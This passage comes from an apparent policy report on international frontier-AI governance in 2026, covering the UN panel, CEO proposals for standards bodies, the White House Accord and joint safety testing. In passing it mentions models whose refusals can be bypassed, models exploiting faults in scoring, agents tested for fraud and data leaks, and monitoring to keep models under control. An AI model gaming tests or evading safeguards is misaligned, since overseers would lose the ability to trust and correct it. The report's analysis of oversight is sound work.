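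The first draft named the same three bodies. Governments removed the names, and the UN then set up much the same arrangement. The three bodies also reviewed the candidates for the panel, and each has its own policies to promote. The UN says that the secretariat supports the panel on request and does not direct the scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation between the secretariat and the scientific work.

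### What the Global Dialogue can decide

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. Resolution 79/325 describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, where governments meet companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. The co-chairs then write a summary. The Dialogue cannot adopt a standard, require a test or oblige a country to change its laws. Ressa and Bengio had both made it sound more powerful than it is. Ressa had told journalists that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", and Bengio had said that the Dialogue had a mandate to find convergence on policy.

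The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion at the meeting, including the "interoperability and compatibility" of different approaches to governing AI. Officials can use the meeting to find out where their rules conflict and which other governments want to resolve those conflicts, but they would have to negotiate any solution elsewhere.

The second session, in New York in 2027, should go a little further. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Governments might agree, for example, that they should be able to compare test results for frontier models.

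The resolution says that the Dialogue should meet every year, but it sets a place and an occasion for only this one further session. The General Assembly may decide at the 2027 review whether the Dialogue and the panel should continue, so it could change or end the panel's mandate before the current members' terms end in February 2029. This gives governments some power over the panel, even though they cannot change its text, and gives the United States another opportunity to oppose the panel.

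Company leaders also have access to governments through a separate UN forum, the AI for Good Global Commission. It was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Common Dreams, citing Axios, named Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame as the commission's co-chairs. The members include Estonian president Alar Karis, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the head of the ITU.

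The commission is not part of the arrangement that governments negotiated in 2025, and the disclosure rules in resolution 79/325 apply only to the panel. Salesforce's chief scientist, Savarese, sits on the panel, and its chief executive co-chairs the commission. This does not prove that the company coordinates the two roles. But an executive who wants to influence how governments respond to the panel's findings can now speak to presidents without first persuading the panel's 40 scientists.

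## The 2026 proposals for a US-led standards body

On 17 June 2026, three weeks before that commission was due to meet, the leaders of the G7 had lunch with another group of AI executives at their summit in Évian-les-Bains. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce. The leaders and executives discussed an international forum, possibly under American leadership, that would set standards for frontier models.

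### The lunch at Évian

Sam Altman sat next to President Trump and spoke first among the executives. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Demis Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter".

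OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies in the room were coalescing around the idea of a forum where democracies could try to agree on standards. He hoped the standards would help countries keep access to frontier models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) also quotes an OpenAI official as saying that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney used to chair.

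Both accounts of this agreement come from the company whose chief executive suggested the forum. The leaders' published texts are more modest. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders adopted nine declarations and promised a harmonised, interoperable framework for protecting children online. They did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, which had been updated only a month earlier.

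In May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane had said that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which China belongs. He said one way to start would be to connect CAISI, the US government's testing centre, with other countries' safety institutes. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) noted that White House officials had indicated they would reject global governance of AI. At Évian, Lehane spoke only of democratic countries, though this may simply have suited the occasion.

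### Pressure from Washington

By the time of the lunch, the government had begun to intervene in the companies' releases. Anthropic had warned in the spring that its Claude Mythos Preview model could create cyber risks worldwide, and the White House responded by drafting an executive order that gave the government 90 days' access to new models before release. Trump put off signing it in late May after objections from industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days and made participation voluntary. It also set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered" and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

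Later that month, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. It issued an export-control order against Anthropic's models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July after tests and negotiations with the department. Hassabis called the order against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

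A developer that could suddenly lose its main product has a strong commercial reason to want a published test and a deadline for the result. OpenAI made this point in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, arguing that neither "an undefined federal process" nor a patchwork of state laws would work. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986, when it accepted limits on CFCs because it expected governments to act anyway.

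However, the export-control order cannot explain all of the companies' proposals. OpenAI published a plan for federal rules on 2 June, and Amodei published his on 10 June, shortly before the order. Hassabis had spent months discussing his plan with officials and rival companies. But the order probably made these ideas more attractive to other companies and the government.

### Who would do what

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the United States to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit their most capable models for outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release.

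Altman proposed an international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others in the Financial Times on 1 July, citing aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as precedents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

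In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published later in July, Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the American stockbrokers it regulates and supervised by a federal agency. The AI body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, and would replace those benchmarks as models became too capable for them, perhaps every three months at first. Hassabis wants it to start work before the end of 2026.

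| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models | Independent evaluators or a government agency | The forum's experts | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who sets the standard | Congress and a federal agency | The forum | The standards body |
| Who enforces it | The agency, possibly through the courts | The forum, by certifying countries and companies and using access to models and markets as leverage | Nobody at first, then the United States by closing its market |
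| Who pays | Public money or a pooled industry fund are among the options | Press accounts mention no funding plan | Mostly industry |
| How other countries come in | A coalition of democracies with compatible standards | They follow the rules in return for access | They build shared standards, starting from the American ones |

### A model that fails a cyber test

Suppose an American developer with billions of dollars in revenue has finished a new model. Testers find that it can break into a replica of a power company's network without human help, and that users can get past its refusals with a little persistence.

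The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay would require the developer to give an independent evaluator access to the model and to an unredacted copy of its risk report. The evaluator would publish a review and say whether it disagreed with the developer. If either concluded that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards, a federal agency could seek a fine or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

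The framework is more tentative than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It offers several optional safeguards against an overbearing agency. One would require the agency to sue the developer before imposing any remedy. Another would let the agency act only on specific violations, such as an evaluator's adverse finding, and not on its own opinion of the risk. The framework also requires evaluators to review a company's risk reports regularly, but does not clearly require a review before each release. So the imagined model might reach the public before the agency could act, unless Congress wrote a stricter rule.

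Hassabis's plan would at first rely on the developer to volunteer the model for up to 30 days before release. The standards body would find the same weakness and tell the company, which could still release the model. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis does not name the federal agency that would enforce this. His rule would also apply only to release, so the developer could keep using the failed model for its own research. Anthropic's framework would at least require a company to report on the risks from especially dangerous models that it uses only internally.

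Under Altman's plan, the forum's experts would find that the model fell short of the agreed standard. The developer could then lose its certification and its access to other participating countries. But the result in the United States would depend on domestic law, and OpenAI's plan of 2 June is weaker than Amodei's on this point. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI would have to evaluate the model before release but could not block it, and that the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. If Congress adopted OpenAI's plan without giving the forum's decisions legal force, Americans could buy a model that other members had rejected.

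Hassabis's plan deals least well with a model whose Chinese developer has already put the weights online. He wants his rules to cover frontier models from any country, including open ones. American companies could presumably no longer offer the model commercially, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. Hassabis warned Axios that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, beyond any government's control.

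### How the plans differ from those of 2023

Altman's plan includes "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", much like the panel proposals of 2023, but assigns this work to a body that would also write the standards and could reward countries for following them. Suleyman and his co-authors, who included Amodei, had insisted that their panel have no regulatory authority. They had also wanted experts from around the world, whereas the new plans start with the United States. Suleyman and Schmidt expected their panel to be cheap, while Hassabis says that the standards body would need substantial funding for skilled staff and large-scale testing.

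Hassabis's new plan leaves out the IPCC-style panel he wanted in 2023. It relies on the standards body's own tests, so the same organisation would produce the evidence and set the passing score. This would save time, but it would remove the separation between those roles that the UN panel's co-chairs considered essential to keeping evidence unbiased.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) keeps such functions more separate. It proposes national regulation, an international agency to harmonise and monitor that regulation, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership of the United States and its allies. Altman's forum would combine parts of several of these institutions.

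In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so an early law could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore campaigned for laws that made developers disclose their tests and incidents, hoping the information would lead to better rules. He now thinks the evidence is strong enough for binding regulation.

The company leaders' proposals are weak evidence that an international panel leads to standards, even though rules followed evidence, as supporters of a scientific panel had hoped. The leaders moved from assessment to standards mainly because of what their own models could do and how Washington reacted. Amodei emphasises evidence from Mythos Preview, his own company's product, and Hassabis cites neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel.

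### The case for American leadership

Most frontier developers are American, so the United States can test their models and impose penalties without waiting for a treaty. It can also make foreign companies comply by controlling access to its large market. The UN took about 17 months from promising a scientific panel to appointing its members, whereas Hassabis hoped to have the standards body running within months.

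In its June plan, OpenAI also argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons that no company can match. A realistic test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may need all of them. Khan accepts that these are real assets. She thinks they are a reason for the government to carry out the evaluations, but they don't justify letting the companies help design the tests, as OpenAI suggests. She also notes that agencies have no workable way to share such secrets with evaluators.

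Politics is another reason to start in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation to a summit in India in February and rejected global governance of AI in his speech there, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration also voted against the UN panel, but it might still accept a body that it leads.

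That argument is less attractive to everyone else. The June order cut off foreign customers of Anthropic's models without warning, including some in allied countries. A government that joins a forum to protect its access would want to know whether Washington could still withdraw that access. Altman's offer of access in return for compliance would be more persuasive if the United States accepted some limit on its power to issue such orders, but none of the three plans clearly provides one.

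### Capture and the advantage of large companies

Companies that fund a standards body could influence it by threatening to cut its budget or offering its staff better-paid jobs. They would also know more than anyone else about the models being tested. In Khan's view, whichever company understands the technology best can keep influencing a body that regularly revises its standards. This problem would be hard to avoid in AI, where standards need frequent revision.

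Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board, which would include winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Companies would help develop the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. These measures address companies' influence over the tests better than their influence over the budget. A compulsory fee would help with the budget because companies could not withhold it.

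Anthropic worries about companies that shop around for a lenient evaluator. Its suggestions include public ratings for evaluators, random assignment of the best ones to developers, and a pooled fund so that no evaluator depends on the company it examines. Random assignment would remove a developer's choice of evaluator, at least in the most serious cases, and a body like FINRA could easily adopt it.

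Another concern is that strict rules would protect the largest developers from competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier. Anthropic would apply the rules only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

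Those thresholds would spare nearly every small company, but they would not help a company trying to join the leaders. Khan compares the requirements in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier tier. Testing might be a minor expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, but a delay of several months could drive away investors or customers. Developers of open models face a further difficulty because they cannot recall a model if a tester later finds a dangerous flaw.

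Brookings objects both to the scope of the standards and to who would write them. It calls the executives' offer "obviously self-serving" and argues that purely technical standards would free the companies from conflicting national rules while letting governments appear to act. It would accept the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. It also wants the standards to cover how companies treat competitors that need their models and computing power.

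Adding competition policy would make the standards more useful to smaller firms but also much harder to agree on. Engineers in several countries can check the result of a cyber test, but governments have long disagreed about how to treat dominant technology companies. A body that had to settle both questions at once might fail to reach agreement on either. Brookings' demand for a civil society seat seems easier to meet, and Hassabis's proposed board could accommodate it.

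### Enforcing a standard

Altman compares AI with aviation and nuclear energy, but inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant. Developers train frontier models in data centres, where outsiders can see little of the work. SiliconANGLE therefore considers enforcement the open question in his plan, since a laboratory could claim to follow the rules while secretly racing ahead.

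The difficulty is smaller for rules about release, because a tester needs access to the finished model, not to the data centre, and customers would notice if a company sold a model without a certificate. It remains serious for rules about training or internal use. Hassabis suggests that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became great enough. Each laboratory would then need a way to know that its rivals had slowed down, which his essay does not provide.

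The plans also depend on measurements that do not exist yet. Khan points out that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, two of the four dangers OpenAI's plan focuses on. Even the tests for cyber and weapons risks lack an agreed method. She expects developing these measurements to take years. Until then, a compulsory evaluation would be only as strict as CAISI's staff could make it before the deadline, because a developer could release its model as soon as the deadline passed.

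Hassabis's voluntary first stage is a reasonable response to this problem. If the early tests turned out to be unreliable, no company would have lost a product because of them. But he says only that formalisation "could quickly follow", and a company that benefited from the voluntary arrangement would have little reason to agree that the tests were ready. Setting a date for the decision on formalisation would make such a delay less likely.

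### Why would China follow?

Altman's forum would reward countries with access to frontier models if they follow the rules. This access would matter most to countries with no developers of their own. China has its own developers, and American companies complain that some of them already use the outputs of American models to build cheaper rivals with fewer safeguards. Exclusion from the American market would also do little harm to a Chinese company with few customers there.

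Amodei does not expect China to join at first. He wants democracies to share advanced chips and the equipment for making them while denying both to their adversaries. The coalition would then gradually admit other countries that met its standards, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei would probably accept part of that description, since he thinks AI could matter more to the balance of power than nuclear weapons did. But tying the standard to an embargo gives China a reason to reject the standard, even if it has no objection to the test itself.

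China has meanwhile been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted at a summit of Pacific economies in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai, its likely headquarters. Chinese officials present the organization as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation. In the same month as the signing, a Chinese government-linked research academy launched an international initiative to pool benchmarks and testing capacity. The United States had already secured support from 34 other countries for a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth, at a Washington meeting about supply chains in June.

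Neither group has adopted a common safety test, so it is too early to speak of two rival sets of standards. A country could also join both. But governments outside an American forum could join the Chinese organisation instead, which weakens the threat of exclusion. The Chinese organisation also gives China less reason to accept a minor role in a body that the United States runs.

Altman replies that rivals have cooperated before. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the IAEA while building up their nuclear arsenals. That precedent fits OpenAI's May proposal better than the forum he proposed in July, because the Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the beginning and did not have to accept rules that the United States and its allies had already written.

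The Beijing summit in May gave some support to a modest version of this argument. Before the American delegation left, officials said they would explore a new channel for regular talks with China about AI. They also planned to raise concerns about Chinese AI. The White House did not immediately respond to Lehane's proposal for a joint body. Two governments can use such a channel to warn each other about a dangerous incident without agreeing on how to test a model or letting the other side's experts examine one. The channel would be much less than OpenAI had suggested, but it would not require either country to accept the other's leadership.

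### What the government has adopted

The administration has so far chosen voluntary reviews and self-regulation. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Axios, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capability.

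On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which had earlier proposed international licensing, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

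- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told journalists the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

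The Accord resembles the first, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan but leaves out most of what would make that plan independent. It creates no separate standards body and no common test. An auditor hired by the developer would examine the hypothetical model that can break into a power company, and the developer's own board would decide how to respond to the result.

Scott Kupor, a leader of the White House task force on AI, argues that outside audits and reports to directors can be as powerful as traditional regulation because of their consequences under securities law. Directors who ignored an auditor's warning, for example, might face claims from investors. The threat is probably strongest for publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent. On the day its president signed the Accord, OpenAI announced a delay to its stock-market listing.

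The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

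The White House calls these "minimum internal standards", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording may allow each company to write its own. If so, six companies could each meet the January deadline with a different standard, and nobody could compare the results. Some of them are also working on shared practices elsewhere, for example through the Appia Foundation. The foundation aims to make safety practices interoperable across organisations and countries, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

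The task force could still recommend something stronger. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work, until about mid-February 2027. It has asked the president's council of science advisers to assess cybersecurity risks, biosecurity risks and the problem of keeping models under control, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The administration is commissioning its own assessment of evidence after declining to support either of the international ones. Kupor has suggested the task force may divide AI regulation among existing federal agencies. He is wary of fixed rules because he thinks they would quickly become obsolete.

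Published accounts of the Accord do not mention a role for other governments, recognition of foreign tests or a plan for an international forum. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises on those subjects separately, in the Paris Declaration, which they signed with nine governments in November.

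## Common tests and common reporting formats

The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 promised to publish test results in a standard format. To keep that promise, they need to agree on what to test, how to test it and what to write down. A model's ability to find software flaws is a good example, because the evidence for it is unusually strong and benchmarks already exist.

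### From a finding to a standard

Both international assessments found that AI models can help discover flaws in software. A committee cannot test for "help", so it would have to define a capability, such as being able to break into a company's network without human guidance. CyberGym, the benchmark the UN panel cited, measures the narrower ability of an AI agent to reproduce a known flaw. A real attacker must also get into the network, move from one machine to another and avoid detection. Researchers know that leading models do well on the narrow task but know much less about how well it predicts success in a whole attack.

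The committee would then write a test protocol, which has to fix the model's tools, instructions and computing power. A model that can run its own code can check whether an attack works and correct it. Rewording the instructions can also change the score. Extra computing power lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts, and the number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, which is about 65% for ten attempts and more than 99% for fifty.

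The same model could therefore score far below or far above a 50% threshold. Testers have to run the attempts instead of relying on the formula, because real attempts are not fully independent. A model that lacks some essential knowledge, for example, may fail every time. Testers also have no accepted rule for deciding when they have tried hard enough to draw out what a model can do, and a criminal group with more money or patience might get further.

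Somebody must also decide which score is too high. Ideally, the threshold would be based on an estimate of the harm. Jackson and colleagues describe one way to estimate this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The method suits cyberattacks because their later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do.

One test score can correspond to very different levels of danger. Suppose an unskilled attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw, then a 50% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of spreading through it and a 40% chance of shutting down a service. Multiplying these gives a 1% overall chance of success. If an AI model raises the chance of finding a flaw to 80%, the overall chance rises to 8%. Against a better-defended company, where the chance of spreading is only 5%, the same model would raise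 the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.8%.

These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for such networks. Existing methods of measuring cyber risk are also of limited use, because they were designed with human attackers in mind, whose abilities change fairly slowly. Even with a reliable estimate, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

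There is more agreement about what a test report should contain. OpenAI lists five things that outside assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose. For the flaw-finding test, they might look like this:

| What the report discloses | Possible entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The system tested | The release version, without its safeguards | Readers could mistake a result for an early version for one about the public model |
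| Tools and test software | A code editor and a debugger, but no internet access | A low score might reflect missing tools |
| Methods of drawing out capabilities | Three sets of instructions, with the best result reported | Poor instructions could hide an ability |
| Resources | Fifty attempts per task, with a fixed limit on computing power | A model that had one attempt could look safer than one that had fifty |
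| Checks on the results | Experts read a sample of successful runs | The model might have found the answers online or exploited a fault in the scoring |

Companies can probably agree to a list like this fairly easily, because it requires no particular result. Deciding who should see the answers is harder. A full account of a successful attack would help other attackers, so the public might get a shorter version than the regulator. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested separating public disclosure from disclosure to institutions and evaluators in this way.

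The last step is a check by someone other than the developer. Government institutes and private evaluators already test frontier models, but Bengio's team found no standardised external audits. An outside tester would need to know that the developer had supplied the version customers would use. Different laboratories would also need to get similar results from the same test, or a developer could choose the laboratory that gave the more favourable score.

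### ISO/IEC and management standards

ISO and IEC set up SC 42, their joint committee on AI, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies from countries that include the United States, China, Germany, India, Brazil and Egypt. Each member has one vote, regardless of the size of its country's AI industry. The national bodies nominate experts to write the drafts, and many of these experts work for companies. OpenAI, for example, takes part in the committee's work.

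*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) identifies several weaknesses in this system. SC 42 acts on proposals that its members approve rather than setting its own agenda. Drafting is slow, and ISO and IEC typically revise standards every five years, although a committee can start a revision sooner. ISO and IEC fund themselves partly by selling standards, so most readers have to pay to see them.

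SC 42 has published documents on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify it.

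Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Customers can learn from it that Anthropic has a system for managing risks, but not how well its models can attack a network, because the standard sets no capability tests or thresholds. Two developers could both hold the certificate and still disagree about which models are too dangerous to release.

This helps explain why management standards came before standards for testing frontier models. Companies with very different products can follow the same procedure, and it does not become outdated whenever models improve. But a procedure that general does little to help a regulator decide what to do about a particular model.

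### Why the European standards ran late

European standards can have a much stronger legal effect. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards organisations. According to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, if the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies.

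The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, who can advise on the law but cannot vote. Groups representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental interests also follow the work. The committee publishes a draft for comment, and national members then vote on it.

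The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023 and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025. The request covers high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. It does not cover the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, so JTC 21 is not writing the test for finding software flaws. Developers of frontier models can use the EU's code of practice instead.

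No standard was ready by the original deadline of April 2025. The committee had started work before legislators finished the AI Act, so its experts had to write specifications for a law that was still changing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. The Commission's criteria also left little room for vague compromises, since under them a standard should not allow arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible.

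The committee could not save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 either, because the Commission concluded that it was unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. The standard and the Act had fundamentally different purposes and definitions of "risk". ISO management standards treat risk mainly as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a flawed hiring system that saves money could be a minor risk to the company but a serious one to applicants.

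The decision shows that a standard may not lead to compatible laws even when many countries have agreed on it. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse some of its documents in Europe, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity. Regulators can use each other's evidence only if the standard behind it addresses the risks their own laws cover.

CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures in October 2025, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at the public comment stage, the organisations would skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The first version could therefore give companies legal protection while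 some objections to it remained unanswered.

The first standard, EN 18286, arrived in July 2026, more than three years after the Commission's original request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for managing the development, documentation and maintenance of high-risk AI systems. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

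Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 mainly standardises an organisation's procedures. Other draft standards deal more directly with AI systems but are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, which covers cybersecurity, was due for public comment in August 2025 but reached that stage only in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish it in January 2027. Their draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, reached the same stage 15 months late, and they plan to publish it in May 2027. Both would miss the organisations' target of late 2026, although the EU has since deferred the duties that these standards support.

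### Government institutes and their joint tests

AI safety and security institutes can act faster because they can run tests without an international vote. Ten governments and the EU endorsed cooperation between such institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That November, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched an international network in San Francisco. The members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The network cannot make binding standards, but its members run joint exercises and publish what they learn about methods.

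In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its abilities in several languages. A second exercise, in early 2025, compared safeguards in ten languages. The institutes reported that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. They also found that the grades an AI model gave the answers did not always match human reviewers' judgments.

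These findings matter for mutual recognition because a Japanese regulator that accepted a British test conducted only in English might miss a weakness that Japanese users could easily find. The regulator could ask for a few extra tests in Japanese instead of repeating the whole assessment, but only if the British report described the original test in enough detail.

A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, including their potential to leak sensitive information, commit fraud and carry out cyberattacks. The institutes said they mainly wanted to understand problems with the testing methods, not to compare the models. The exercise therefore produced useful experience for standards committees but no passing score that a regulator could adopt. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

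The institutes also test models that developers have not yet released. In the United States, CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and the UK's institute improved its systems. Such agreements give testers better access than a public benchmark would, but they are voluntary, and each company has its own.

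It is also unclear how CAISI's tests relate to President Trump's June order, which created voluntary government access to new models. The order gave the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A developer could therefore give the government access to the same model through two separate processes. If the agencies used different methods, the United States would have to make its tests compatible with each other before it could expect other countries to recognise them.

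*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests dividing the work among different groups of countries. Institutes in like-minded countries could set safety thresholds, which depend partly on how much risk a society will accept. The United States and China might be able to agree on plans for responding to incidents, and a global body such as SC 42 could standardise methods for understanding how models work. This division reflects the fact that a small group can act quickly but lacks legitimacy elsewhere. However, it would leave thresholds, which matter most for a release decision, to a group that excludes China and most other countries.

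### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026, the day of the lunch at Évian, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, a new organisation to turn existing standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which develop or supply AI models; the chip designer Arm; industrial companies such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric; the testing company Nemko; and the AI insurance company Armilla AI. The list does not include Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese developers.

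Appia's specifications are written by its members in working groups that any member can join, and a steering committee decides matters such as whether to develop certification schemes. The Appia Foundation plans an advisory board for universities, governments and civil society, but these groups would not help write the specifications. When the foundation launched, it had published a white paper and its members were still drafting the specifications. It promises to make the specifications freely available, although some may refer to standards that readers have to buy.

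Appia's most useful idea is to let companies along the supply chain reuse evidence from their suppliers. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling assistant from a software company, which built it on an OpenAI model. OpenAI would show that the model met the relevant criteria, and the software company could reuse that evidence and would have to assess only what it had added. The hospital would remain responsible for how its staff used the product. Without this arrangement, every customer might ask OpenAI for slightly different tests.

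The idea works less well when a customer changes how the model behaves. A test of a model without tools provides little evidence about an agent that can read email and make payments. Appia's specifications would therefore have to state when evidence stops being valid, for example after a company fine-tunes a model or gives it new tools.

Companies have a commercial interest in this work. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton, who helped introduce the company's 2024 plan for international governance, expects Appia to produce "more consistent, assessable evidence across organizations and jurisdictions". That is close to the definition of regulatory interoperability. But the Appia Foundation's specifications have no legal force of their own, and the foundation acknowledges that each jurisdiction decides whether conforming to them satisfies a legal duty. The Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001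 suggests that regulators will not accept Appia's specifications automatically.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

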